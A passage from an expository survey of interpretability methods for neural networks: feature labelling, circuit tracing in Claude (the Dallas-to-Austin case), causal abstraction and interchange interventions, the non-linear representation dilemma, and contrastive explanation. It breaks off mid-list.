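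They also examine attention, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query for the token that receives information and a key for every token that might supply it, and a closer match moves more information. Liu and Deng apply the next layer's weights to the feature directions to get the query qᵢ that feature i would contribute and the key kⱼ that feature j would contribute. Their match is

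sᵢⱼ = qᵢ · kⱼ / √n

where n is the number of entries in a query. A feature with high scores can redirect attention without promoting any recognisable word.

Liu and Deng call a feature semantic if its ten highest-scoring tokens are similar in spelling and in the model's own representation, and if a few tokens dominate its scores. When features were scored by the output tokens they promote, about a quarter of those in two Gemma-2 models qualified, averaged over layers. That share depends on cut-offs set at the median of a single layer, so it is not an objective count of meaningful features. The pattern across layers was much less sensitive to the cut-offs. In Llama-3.1 8B, almost no early features promoted a coherent set of tokens, while over half did in the last layer. Many early features instead responded to a coherent set of input tokens, so looking only at output tokens would miss what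 they do.

They checked the predictions by ablation. For 100 semantic features in each layer tested, they removed each feature on the text that activated it most and measured the change in the logit of its top token. For comparison, they removed a non-semantic feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of similar length. The semantic feature had the larger effect in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the layer and model. Its median effect was between 0.8 and 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for the non-semantic feature.

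Tests also supported the predictions about attention. Removing a feature that the weights identified as having a specialised query typically changed the relevant attention at least 43 times as much as removing a comparable feature. For specialised keys, the ratio was between 9 and 37. These tests used only the text on which each feature was most active, so they do not measure how much the features matter at ordinary strengths. They do show that some features have large, specific effects that a verbal label would leave out.

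### Steering an image model

Image features pose a further problem, because an image encoder has no vocabulary of output tokens. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* gets around this with models that combine an image encoder with a language model. The researchers give the encoder a plain white image, add the feature's direction at every position in one layer, and ask the language model what it sees:

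h′ = h(blank image) + αd

The answer becomes the label. This requires a single pass through the model and no collection of images.

The researchers tested each label by having an image generator draw pictures from it. The scores below give the probability that such a picture activates the feature more than a random photograph does. For the methods that use top images, a heatmap marked where the feature was active.

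| Labels written from | Gemma 3 | InternVL3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Steering on a blank image | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| The five top images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| The five top images, with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did worst, but the test measures what activates the feature, so it favours labels written from activating images. Steering's labels also improved as the researchers used larger language models, from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters. The combined method did best on all four measures.

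Steering was most useful when a feature's top images shared something irrelevant. For one feature, the label from the top images described a bird perched on a flowering branch, while the steering label described only branches and berries. Photographs of branches often contain birds, whereas steering starts from a blank image. The researchers examined the 300 features on which the two methods differed most in how well their labels matched the active region. In InternVL3, the top images gave 125 of these a label about an animal, while steering gave them one about the background. This figure doesn't show how common the problem is, because the researchers chose the features on which the methods disagreed most.

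A causal explanation can also identify what makes the feature fire. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, studied a feature they labelled "Despair", which was most active on a patch of floor in the background of a picture. They traced its activation back through the network and found that it came mainly from spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The feature fired only when a frowning face was present too. Attention mixes information from across an image, so the place where a feature fires need not contain what made it fire. The researchers also tested many features by adding patches of the original picture to a blank one. Patches chosen by tracing causes restored the activation better than patches chosen because the feature was active there.

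### From causes to mechanisms

We can know a feature's causes and effects without knowing the steps between them. A drug trial can show that a drug causes recovery without showing how, and steering the classifier shows that a feature raises the "retriever" score without showing how. The philosophers known as the new mechanists hold that a good explanation describes these steps. In 2000, Machamer, Darden and Craver described mechanisms as entities engaged in activities, such as pushing or attracting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most mechanists agree that a mechanism is an organised system whose parts work together to produce an outcome.

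Philosophers disagree about how much detail an explanation needs. Carl Craver has argued that the Hodgkin-Huxley model of how nerve cells fire is only a "mechanism sketch". The original model gave a role to the opening and closing of channels in the cell's membrane but did not specify the molecular processes that open and close them. Critics reply that leaving out detail can improve an explanation. The same dispute arises for neural networks, where describing every multiplication would give a complete account but not a useful one.

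Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, recommend that AI researchers borrow the methods of the life sciences. Researchers would divide a behaviour into smaller functions, assign each function to a part of the network, and test the assignment by experiment. Their example is CLIP, an image model that classified an apple as a phone when someone stuck a label reading "phone" on it. Knowing that the label influenced the answer doesn't explain why CLIP relied on writing. Researchers later found neurons in CLIP that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and to predict in new cases.

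### Dallas, Texas and Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the steps behind a single answer from a language model. They asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to complete the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it might have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training data.

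Claude's neurons are polysemantic, so the researchers first built a substitute with features that are easier to interpret. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) describes the method, which replaces the model's MLP layers with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to predict those layers' output from a small number of active features. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs the activation it reads, a transcoder reproduces the result of a computation, so researchers can trace how one feature affects another. The transcoder for Claude had 30 million features.

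The best substitute for a smaller, 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. To study a particular prompt, the researchers therefore add corrections that make the substitute's activations and output match the original's exactly. They also copy the original's attention patterns and treat them as fixed. Even then, the substitute may reach the same answer by different steps.

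Lindsey and colleagues drew a graph of the features active on the Dallas prompt and their effects on one another, removed the minor ones, and grouped related features by hand. In the graph, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" activated "say a capital" features, which promote naming a capital. The "Texas" and "say a capital" features together activated features that promote the word "Austin". They also found a shortcut alongside this two-step route.

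To test this hypothesis, which was based on the substitute, the researchers intervened on Claude itself. They inhibited one group of features at a time by setting it to a negative multiple of its usual strength, a stronger change than ablation. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened "Texas" and "say Austin" but hardly affected "say a capital", and Claude named other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but left "Texas" largely unchanged. When they inhibited "say a capital", Claude completed the sentence with something other than a capital.

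The researchers then ran the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and got a matching graph, with "California" features where the "Texas" features had been. When they inhibited the "Texas" features on the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. If the answer had depended only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, swapping the state features should not have produced the new state's capital. Other swaps worked too, though some features for places that are not US states had to be activated more strongly.

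The "Texas" features are units of the substitute, not of Claude. But each one adds certain directions to the activations, and the researchers added or subtracted these directions in Claude's own activations. Claude itself then answered "Sacramento", which is good evidence that later parts of Claude use something in those directions as information about the state. The experiment does not show that Claude's computation divides into the same features as the substitute's. The swap resembles an interchange intervention, which tests whether part of a network plays the role of a chosen variable in an algorithm.

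Some of the agreement between the graph and the interventions was guaranteed. The procedure holds activations at their altered values up to a chosen layer, so direct effects on features before that layer must match the graph. Lindsey and colleagues regard the effects on Claude's output as the most important evidence, because the procedure doesn't guarantee that those effects will match the graph. They also report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases come from that quarter.

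### Standards for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of neural networks that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A model-level explanation covers the network itself, not the prompts, tools and sampling methods of the larger system around it. For a language model, this means explaining how the network assigns probabilities to the next token. An ontic explanation refers to real entities in the network, not just to ideas that help people make predictions. A causal-mechanistic explanation gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, rather than a correlation, a general law or a statement of purpose. A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

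The Dallas explanation is model-level, and it led to a risky prediction about Sacramento. Its causal chain has gaps because the researchers could not interpret the corrections and did not explain the attention patterns. The ontic requirement is the hardest to assess because the explanation uses features of a substitute model. By the same standards, a VocabProj label can be correct and testable without being a mechanistic explanation, because it gives no intermediate steps.

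Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish an explanation that reproduces a network's outputs from one that reproduces its internal steps. They call the second kind explanatorily faithful, and measure it by how closely the explanation's predicted activations match the network's at each layer. On a single prompt, the corrected substitute for Claude would pass this test automatically, because its corrections make the activations match. Ameisen and colleagues use a more demanding test. They disturb both the substitute and the original, and check whether the two respond in the same way.

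Several explanations may meet the basic requirements, so researchers also need grounds for choosing among them. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) proposes a set of explanatory virtues, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The virtues are drawn from Bayesian statistics and from the work of Thomas Kuhn, David Deutsch and other philosophers of science. Below, E is an explanation and x₁, x₂, … are the observations.

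| Virtue | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The probability of the observations if E is true, P(x₁, x₂, … given E) |
| Descriptiveness | How well E accounts for each observation separately |
| Co-explanation | How much better E accounts for the observations together than separately |
| Precision | How strongly E favours some possible observations over others |
| Power and unification | The parts of precision that concern single observations and the links between them |
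| Prior | The probability of E given background theory |
| Consistency | E contains no contradictions |
| Simplicity | E has few entities, a short description, or a short program that generates it |
| Fruitfulness | E succeeds on data that researchers did not have when they proposed it |
| Falsifiability | E makes testable predictions |
| Being hard to vary | No small change to E improves its log accuracy minus its complexity |
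| Nomologicity | E appeals to general laws or principles about neural networks |

Co-explanation is the least familiar of these. Its formula is

log P(x₁, x₂, … given E) − (log P(x₁ given E) + log P(x₂ given E) + …)

Suppose E predicts that two features fire together on half of all inputs and never fire separately. On an input where both fire, each observation has a probability of 1/2, and so does the pair. If the features were independent, the pair would have a probability of 1/4. The co-explanation is therefore log(1/2) − log(1/4) = log 2, or one bit.

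Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat falsifiability and a causal mechanism as essential virtues of an explanation. When choosing between explanations that have both, they give most weight to simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary. They conclude that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general principles. Labelling features one at a time encourages this neglect, because no label has to fit with the others. The Dallas explanation does better because one chain from city to state to capital covers both the Dallas and the Oakland prompts, while an explanation based on memorised answers would need a separate entry for each city.

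## Explaining a feature as a variable in an algorithm

The route from Dallas to Texas to Austin amounts to a short algorithm: find the state that contains the city, then find that state's capital. The state is a variable in this algorithm, and "Texas" and "California" are two of its values. The theory of causal abstraction makes such explanations exact. On this view, we explain a feature by showing that it acts as a named variable in a simpler algorithm that the network carries out.

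### Swapping values between two runs

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduces the idea with a network that adds three numbers, a, b and c. A person might add a and b to get a subtotal S, then add c. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and represents S at some intermediate stage of its computation.

To test this, we treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. The network is the low-level model, and its variables are neurons. The algorithm is the high-level model, and its variables are a, b, c, S and the output. An alignment map pairs each high-level variable with a part of the network and specifies how to read the variable's value from that part. The pairing matters because, as *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points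 out, two models can agree under corresponding interventions even if we don't know where the network represents each variable.

The test is an interchange intervention, which copies a value from a run on one input (the source) into a run on another (the base). Take (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source. In the algorithm, the base gives S = 3 and an output of 6, while the source gives S = 9. If we replace the base's S with the source's, the algorithm outputs 9 + 3 = 12. We then make the same swap in the network, copying the activations of the part that supposedly holds S. If the hypothesis is right, the network's output must also change from 6 to 12. An output of 15 would suggest that the part holds the full total, and an output of 9 would suggest that it holds c.

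One pair of inputs is not enough. With these numbers, an algorithm that adds b and c first also predicts 12, because 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. A source of (4, 5, 9) separates the two hypotheses, since the first still predicts 12 and the second predicts 15. Researchers therefore test many pairs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA):

IIA = pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap / pairs tested

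An IIA of 100% on all possible pairs would mean that the algorithm matches the network exactly under these swaps.

This is a stricter test than probing, in which researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a property from the activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. That information would fail an interchange intervention test, because swapping it would change nothing. They also tried the method on two language models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another when both contain words such as "every" and "no". The BERT-based model got 88% of these problems right and partly matched an algorithm that works up from the words to the whole sentence. The other model got 46% right and showed no such match.

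### Finding the direction by training

The part of a network that holds S need not be a neuron. Suppose a layer has two neurons with the values

h₁ = 0.6S − 0.8c and h₂ = 0.8S + 0.6c

and the network's output is −0.2h₁ + 1.4h₂, which always equals S + c. For the base (1, 2, 3) the activation is (−0.6, 4.2), and for the source (4, 5, 6) it is (0.6, 10.8).

| Copied from the source | New activation | Output |
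|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (−0.6, 4.2) | 6 |
| First neuron | (0.6, 4.2) | 5.76 |
| Second neuron | (−0.6, 10.8) | 15.24 |
| Value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) | (3, 9) | 12 |

The activation's value along the direction (0.6, 0.8) equals S, so this direction, rather than either neuron, corresponds to S. The last row of the table is therefore activation patching with S as the feature's strength.

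In a real layer with hundreds of neurons, nobody can guess the direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search, which finds it by training. The search starts with an arbitrary rotation of the activation space. For each pair of inputs, it rotates both activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates the result back, and runs the rest of the network. The algorithm supplies the correct answer, such as 12. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation to make that answer more probable:

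loss = average of −log p(the algorithm's answer after the swap)

*Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) notes that the network and the algorithm stay fixed and only the alignment changes. The search for an alignment needs a hypothesis at the start, whereas an SAE learns its latents without one.

Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied the search to GPT-2 small after training it to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without error. They looked in each of the model's 12 layers for 256 directions that could together serve as a chosen variable. Up to layer 4 they could locate each of the three numbers separately, so the model had not yet added any of them. At layer 11 they could locate only the total. The change in between was gradual. The subtotal a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 reads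 from left to right and can combine the first two numbers before it reaches the third. No subtotal fitted perfectly in these layers, so the researchers concluded that the model represents different quantities for different inputs. They proposed combining several algorithms, with the input determining which one applies.

One hypothesis, that the network computes the whole sum in one step and then outputs it, scored 100% in every layer. That hypothesis would be true of anything that gets the right answer, so a high IIA is informative only if the algorithm has intermediate steps that the network might have lacked.

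### What it is to compute something

The method also bears on the philosophical question of what makes it true that a physical system, such as a brain, carries out a particular computation. An early answer was that a system does so if we can map its states onto the computation's states so that the two sequences match. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that this answer makes such claims trivial, because a free choice of mapping lets ordinary objects count as carrying out almost any computation. David Chalmers replied that the system must also have parts whose causal relations mirror those between the parts of the computation.

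Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use causal abstraction to say exactly what this mirroring is. A system L carries out a computation H if we can redescribe L's variables with an invertible function from some permitted class, such as rotations, and then group the new variables so that interventions on L and H correspond. For each such intervention i on L,

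τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

Here Run gives the values of all variables after an intervention, τ translates the system's values into the computation's, and ω translates the intervention. In the addition example, the left side means making the swap in the network and then reading off S, c and the output. The right side means setting S to 9 in the algorithm and running it. Both give S = 9, c = 3 and an output of 12.

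This account treats a representation as a variable in an algorithm. In one task used with children and chimpanzees, participants see two pairs of objects and judge whether both pairs stand in the same relation. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched, and "no" if only one matches. A natural algorithm for this task computes a variable B₁ for whether the first pair matches and B₂ for whether the second does, then compares them. Researchers found that a neural network trained on the task implements this algorithm, though they had to rotate its activations to see it.

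Geiger, Harding and Icard set three conditions for part of the network to represent "the second pair matches". The part must carry information about whether the pair matches, the system must use that information to do the task, and the part must be able to misrepresent whether the pair matches. If we assume that the inputs and outputs already have meanings, a part aligned with B₂ meets the first two conditions because of its causal role. On this view, the direction (0.6, 0.8) in the small adding network represents the sum of the first two numbers because it plays the causal role of S.

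It is harder to show that the network can misrepresent an input. Suppose it treats one particular mismatched pair as a match and so gives the wrong answer. An algorithm that includes this exception would fit the network perfectly, and in that algorithm the variable has the value it should, so the network hasn't misrepresented the pair. To call the case an error, we have to prefer the simpler algorithm without the exception, even though it has a lower IIA. Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest that the simpler algorithm might predict the network's behaviour better in new cases, or that a larger system might treat the wrong answer as something to correct.

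### The non-linear representation dilemma

The definition doesn't specify which redescriptions are allowed. Distributed alignment search uses rotations, but a more general alignment map φ can be any invertible function. Researchers apply φ to both activations, swap some coordinates, and apply its inverse to the result. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under five assumptions, if any invertible φ is allowed, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task with an IIA of 100%.

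| Assumption | How plausible it is |
|---|---|
| The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on | True of text and digital images |
| In every layer, different inputs give different activations | Almost certain for untrained transformers, if they compute with unlimited precision |
| In every layer, for each possible answer, some activation leads to that answer | Usually true of language models, with known exceptions |
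| The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer | Likely for large networks and reasonable algorithms |
| The network solves the task | Researchers normally check this first |

The proof builds φ as an enormous lookup table. By the second assumption, each activation identifies its input. There are countably many inputs but uncountably many real numbers, so φ can convert each activation into a list of coordinates, each of which encodes the whole input. We can then call the first coordinate S, since the input determines a + b. If we replace that coordinate for (1, 2, 3) with its value for (4, 5, 6), we get a list whose first entry encodes (4, 5, 6) and whose other entries encode (1, 2, 3). No ordinary input produces this mixture, so we can choose where the inverse of φ sends it. The proof chooses an activation from which the network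 outputs 12, which exists by the third assumption. There are enough such activations to give every mixture its own, which keeps φ invertible.

An algorithm that adds b and c first needs only a different table. For the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 9), the table for adding a and b first leads to an activation for 12, and the table for adding b and c first leads to an activation for 15. How the network actually adds is irrelevant, because the answers come from the table. The only reason the theorem doesn't apply to the two-neuron layer above is that the layer violates the second assumption. It stores S and c, so (1, 2, 3) and (2, 1, 3) give the same activation, and no map can recover a and b from it.

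Sutter and colleagues also tested whether training would find such a map, since the proof shows only that one exists. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs of objects and compared rotations with flexible non-linear maps, themselves neural networks. With rotations, the IIA of two algorithms fell substantially in the third layer, which would normally suggest that the variables had become harder to find there. With non-linear maps, it was nearly perfect in every layer. The most complex map also reached more than 80% on an untrained network with random weights. The exception was an algorithm that copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed near 50% with every map, which the researchers attribute to the limited capacity of their non-linear maps.

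They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete sentences that introduce two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and end with "Kristi gave it to", where the correct answer is "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the two names come in the same order both times or in reverse. Only the two larger models learned the task, but non-linear maps gave a near-perfect IIA for untrained models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to do the task around training step 3,000, yet the most complex map matched it to the algorithm almost perfectly at every step, including step 0. The map can do this because it influences what the network outputs after a swap, even if the network gets the original sentence wrong.

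Researchers who allow only linear maps may miss variables that the network stores in some other way, but if they allow any map, a perfect score is no evidence that the network uses the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to choose a point in between. Probing raised the same problem earlier, since a powerful enough probe can learn to compute a property itself instead of finding it in the activations.

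### Restricting the maps

The simplest reply is to keep the maps linear. In the Pythia experiment, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model learned the task and was nearly perfect only at the end of training, as one would hope from a test of whether the model uses the algorithm. Sutter and colleagues share the intuition that this pattern favours linear maps but say they can't justify it formally. They also found that a linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy, so even a linear map may learn some of the task.

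A weakness of this reply is that it assumes an answer to a question researchers want to investigate, which is how networks store information. Some departures from the simplest picture are harmless. For example, language models place the days of the week on a circle, which takes up two directions instead of one but still lies in a plane that a linear map can isolate. Small recurrent networks trained to repeat a sequence of symbols are a more serious case. They encode each symbol in the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the vector's size, so a single line holds the same symbol at several positions. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no case in which a pretrained large language model stored a causal variable non-linearly.

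*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) has since shown that linear maps can also produce false matches. Suppose a layer contains a number g that records the gender of a sentence's subject (−1 for masculine, 1 for feminine) and a number n that controls the verb, which is plural if n is positive. In English, a subject's gender has no effect on whether the verb is plural. But we can use an invertible linear map to define new coordinates u = g and v = n − 2g. A sentence about one man has g = −1 and n = −1, so u = −1 and v = 1. If we copy u = 1 from a sentence about one woman, keep v = 1 and convert back, we get n = v + 2u = 3, and the network produces a plural verb. Gender then appears to determine whether the verb is plural, although the link exists only in the map. The paper calls this a parasite feature.

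They found a parasite feature in the language model Pythia-1B using a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates, which is only slightly more flexible than a rotation alone. They also proved that pure rotations can produce parasite features under stricter conditions.

Their other example tests a plausible hypothesis, unlike the idea that gender controls the verb. Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers with 99.1% accuracy, and one might expect it to have a variable for carrying the one. If the base is 27 + 64 and the source is 18 + 11, which needs no carry, replacing the base's carry variable with the source's should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find this variable, but the more flexible map found two dimensions in which such swaps worked well. However, one direction in these dimensions separated sums with a carry from sums without one, and a direction at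 right angles to it raised or lowered the answer by ten. These directions can coincide for a genuine feature. Removing both dimensions lowered accuracy only to 98.8%, compared with an average of 99.12% after removing two random dimensions. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this is strong evidence, though not proof, that Llama doesn't use these dimensions to add.

### Demanding more than a match

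Another reply is to require that an alignment also work on inputs unlike those used to find it. The lookup table in the proof would fail, since it has no entries for inputs its maker did not consider. Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear map on sentences with one set of names, and its IIA was low on sentences with other names.

Geiger, Harding and Icard base their answer to the dilemma on this requirement. They accept that, if every map is allowed, every network meeting the theorem's assumptions implements every algorithm for its task. They consider this claim true but undemanding, because the map does let someone control the network as the algorithm prescribes, but it may lack explanatory value. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by computing B₁ and B₂, we can predict that the child will also manage pairs of arrows. We cannot make such a prediction about a network when an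 arbitrary table links it to the same algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect an alignment to generalise when it uses vehicles native to the way the system works.

This reply requires someone to decide which new inputs belong to the same task. Held-out test examples are too easy, since the non-linear maps for untrained networks and the parasite features both worked on them. Harder tests can be ambiguous, because a failure on new names might mean that the network doesn't use the algorithm or that the map was trained on too few names. The reply also makes explanation depend partly on what people want to predict, so two researchers could agree on every fact about a network's responses to swaps and still disagree about whether an algorithm explains the network.

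A theory of how networks encode information would give a reason to allow some maps and exclude others. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) offers one principle for probes. An invertible linear change to a network's activations, plus a constant shift, leaves the structure they contain intact, so a suitable family of probes should be equally able to find that structure before and after. Extended to alignment maps, the principle would count against using only rotations, because a rotation combined with a stretch is no longer a rotation. It would favour the wider family of linear maps, which is more prone to parasite features, so a rule that respects the structure of activations does not guarantee that a match reflects how the network computes.

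*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) instead adds assumptions under which the data determine the high-level variables, apart from trivial differences. It tests the theory on simulated systems whose correct abstraction is known, and gives qualitative evidence from a network that does arithmetic. But to apply such proofs to a trained network, researchers must show that it meets their assumptions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) asks researchers to at least state these assumptions. For causal abstraction, the main one is that the network still corresponds to the algorithm during an intervention.

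Researchers can also compare the algorithms of two networks without first writing one down. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, treat a match with a proposed algorithm as necessary but not sufficient. They make variants of each network by changing parts that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then score from 0 to 1 whether the activations of two networks are as similar to each other as to those of their own variants. They tried this on 600 transformers built to use six known methods of checking whether a list contains each of the numbers from 1 to 10 exactly once. Pairs that used the same method scored high. Pairs that used different methods based on sorting averaged 0.43, and pairs in which one network sorted and the other counted averaged 0.01. The measure of similarity is linear, so this approach also depends on an assumption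 about encoding. It can show that two networks probably use the same algorithm, but researchers still have to work out what the algorithm is before they can identify a feature with one of its variables.

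## Explaining a feature by contrast with alternatives

An interchange intervention shows what a network would have done if one variable had taken a different value. On the contrastive view, explaining an event always means explaining why it happened rather than some alternative that did not. Philosophers call this alternative the foil.

### Why this rather than that

*Pragmatics of Explanation* (van Fraassen, 1980) defines an explanation as an answer to a why-question. It describes such a question by its topic, which is the fact to be explained; its contrast class, which contains the topic and its foils; and its relevance relation, which determines what kind of fact can count as an answer. Suppose someone asks why an image classifier answered "retriever". The contrast class might be "retriever" and "cat", or "retriever" and "spaniel". The relevance relation might admit only facts about the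 classifier's features, or facts about its training images instead.

People often leave the contrast class unstated. *Explanation's Many Contrasts* discusses the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?", which might mean why Adam rather than Satan ate it, why he ate it rather than leaving it alone, or why he ate it rather than a pear. Hunger could explain why he didn't leave it alone, but not why he chose it over a pear. Khalifa, who defends the contrastive view, points out that "Why did Jane rather than John do well in chemistry?" needs a very different answer from "Why did Jane do well in chemistry rather than in biology?"

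Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen does not adequately limit the relevance relation. His definition allows someone to treat the phase of the moon as relevant to the classifier's answer. The philosopher Peter Lipton proposed a stricter rule, the difference condition, which Miller's *Contrastive Explanation* (2018) quotes. To explain why P happened rather than Q, we have to cite a cause of P that has no counterpart among the events that led to Q not happening.

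Lipton imagines that Johnson has won a race at high altitude. If Johnson runs especially well in thin air and Christie does not, the altitude may explain why Johnson rather than Christie won. But if a third runner, Williams, shares this talent, the altitude can't explain why Johnson finished ahead of Williams. The difference condition requires a cause of Johnson's win that has no counterpart in the other runner's case, and Johnson's talent for altitude meets that requirement for Christie but not for Williams.

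A contrastive question can be easier to answer than the ordinary questions it supposedly combines. This is the usual reply to the objection that asking why Johnson rather than Christie won is simply asking why Johnson won and why Christie did not. Suppose Smith had syphilis and developed paresis, a late complication of the disease, while Jones never had syphilis. Smith's syphilis explains why he rather than Jones has paresis, but it does much less to explain why he has paresis at all, since most people with syphilis never get it.

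*Explanation's Many Contrasts* also uses the case to argue, against van Fraassen, that not every contrast involves a contrast class, a set of alternatives to what happened. Smith's illness and Jones's illness are not alternatives, because both men could have fallen ill.

Gijsbers (2018) tries to reconcile the two sides. He accepts that someone can ask why a thing happened without a foil in mind, but argues that such a person must want to know about everything that made a difference. Nobody can supply all of that, so the explanations people give are partial.

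Classifiers usually convert scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which depends only on the differences between scores. Adding ten to every score, for example, leaves the probabilities unchanged. A full explanation of why a classifier answered "retriever" would therefore cover how far "retriever" scored above every other answer, and naming a foil selects one of those differences.

### Contrasts between outputs

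When a network picks one answer from a list, each of the other answers is a possible foil. Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, worked out what this means for the last step of a neural classifier. That step computes the score of each class i as wᵢ · h, where h is the final activation and wᵢ is the class's own direction. The gap between the fact (the class the network chose) and the foil is then

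u · h, where u = w_fact − w_foil

The network prefers the fact if this number is positive. Any direction at right angles to u adds equally to both scores, so it has no bearing on the choice between them. Jacovi and colleagues remove all such directions at once by projecting the activation onto u:

C(h) = ((u · h) / (u · u)) u

If a feature in this last layer has direction d, each unit of its strength widens the gap by u · d. For the invented feature, u · d is 2.0 when the foil is "cat" and 0.1 when the foil is "spaniel".

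To measure how much a factor matters to a contrast, the researchers remove the factor and see how far the fact's share of the probability falls:

δ = p_fact / (p_fact + p_foil) before removal − the same ratio after removal

The table shows this measure for the picture on which the feature had a strength of 3 and the scores were 9.0 for "retriever", 8.5 for "spaniel" and 4.0 for "cat".

| Foil | Gap with the feature | Gap without it | Share of "retriever" before | Share after | δ |
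|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Cat" | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| "Spaniel" | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.07 |

The feature explains why the classifier answered "retriever" rather than "cat", because "cat" would have won without it. It hardly explains why the classifier answered "retriever" rather than "spaniel". The feature contributes 0.3, more than half of the small gap between those two scores, but "retriever" would still have won without it.

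Jacovi and colleagues found equally large differences between foils in a real model. They trained the language model RoBERTa to identify which of 27 professions a short biography describes, then hid the names and pronouns to see which choices depended on them. The table gives δ in percentage points, averaged over biographies.

| Model's answer | Foil | Effect of names and pronouns |
|---|---|---|
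| Paralegal | Attorney | 10.5 |
| Paralegal | Accountant | 1.2 |
| Paralegal | Composer | 0.02 |
| Nurse | Physician | 3.5 |
| Nurse | Paralegal | 0.07 |

Men make up 9% of the paralegals and 9% of the nurses in this dataset, but 62% of the attorneys and 47% of the physicians. The model used names and pronouns mainly to separate similar professions with different proportions of men. Names and pronouns were almost no use for telling nurses from paralegals. An explanation without a foil, such as "the model uses names and pronouns to recognise nurses", would be true but would hide this pattern.

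They found a similar pattern in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Such models tend to answer "follows" when the sentences share their words. Removing information about shared words had an effect of 0.433 when the foil was "neither", but only 0.006 when it was "contradicts".

A single contrast leaves out much of what the model relied on. The researchers took biographies the model had classed as paralegal and kept only one direction of the representation at a time. Keeping only the direction that separates paralegals from attorneys changed the model's probabilities about six times as much as keeping only the direction that separates paralegals from surgeons. The first direction omits what paralegals and attorneys have in common, which helps the model rule out the other 25 professions.

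The method also does not explain the features themselves. Jacovi and colleagues explicitly set aside the question of why a particular neuron received a particular activation. An activation has no list of alternative answers, so a contrastive explanation of it has to compare the input with other inputs.

### Contrasts between inputs

Suppose we ask why a feature fired on one picture rather than on another. As with Smith and Jones, the two events are not alternatives, since the feature could have fired on both. The difference condition still applies, so we look for something in the first picture that has no counterpart in the second. The more alike the pictures are, the fewer candidates remain. Matched negatives, which resemble the activating inputs but do not activate the feature, are therefore the most informative foils.

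*Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) describes an early method called FALCON, which used contrasting images to clean up labels. FALCON extracted one set of words from images that strongly activated a neuron and another from similar images that did not, then deleted from the first set every word that also appeared in the second. This can delete a word that is partly right. Only about 20% of neurons met FALCON's criteria for being explainable, so its designers turned to groups of neurons that fire together, which required searching many combinations.

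Bouanani and colleagues returned to single units and replaced the deletion of words with subtraction. Their method relies on CLIP, which turns images and text into vectors in the same space, so that a picture of a spider lies near the word "spider". It has four steps:

1. Collect the 30 images that most activate the unit.
2. For each one, find the most similar image, as judged by CLIP, among those that activate the unit less than average.
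3. Subtract from each activating image's vector what it shares with its partner.
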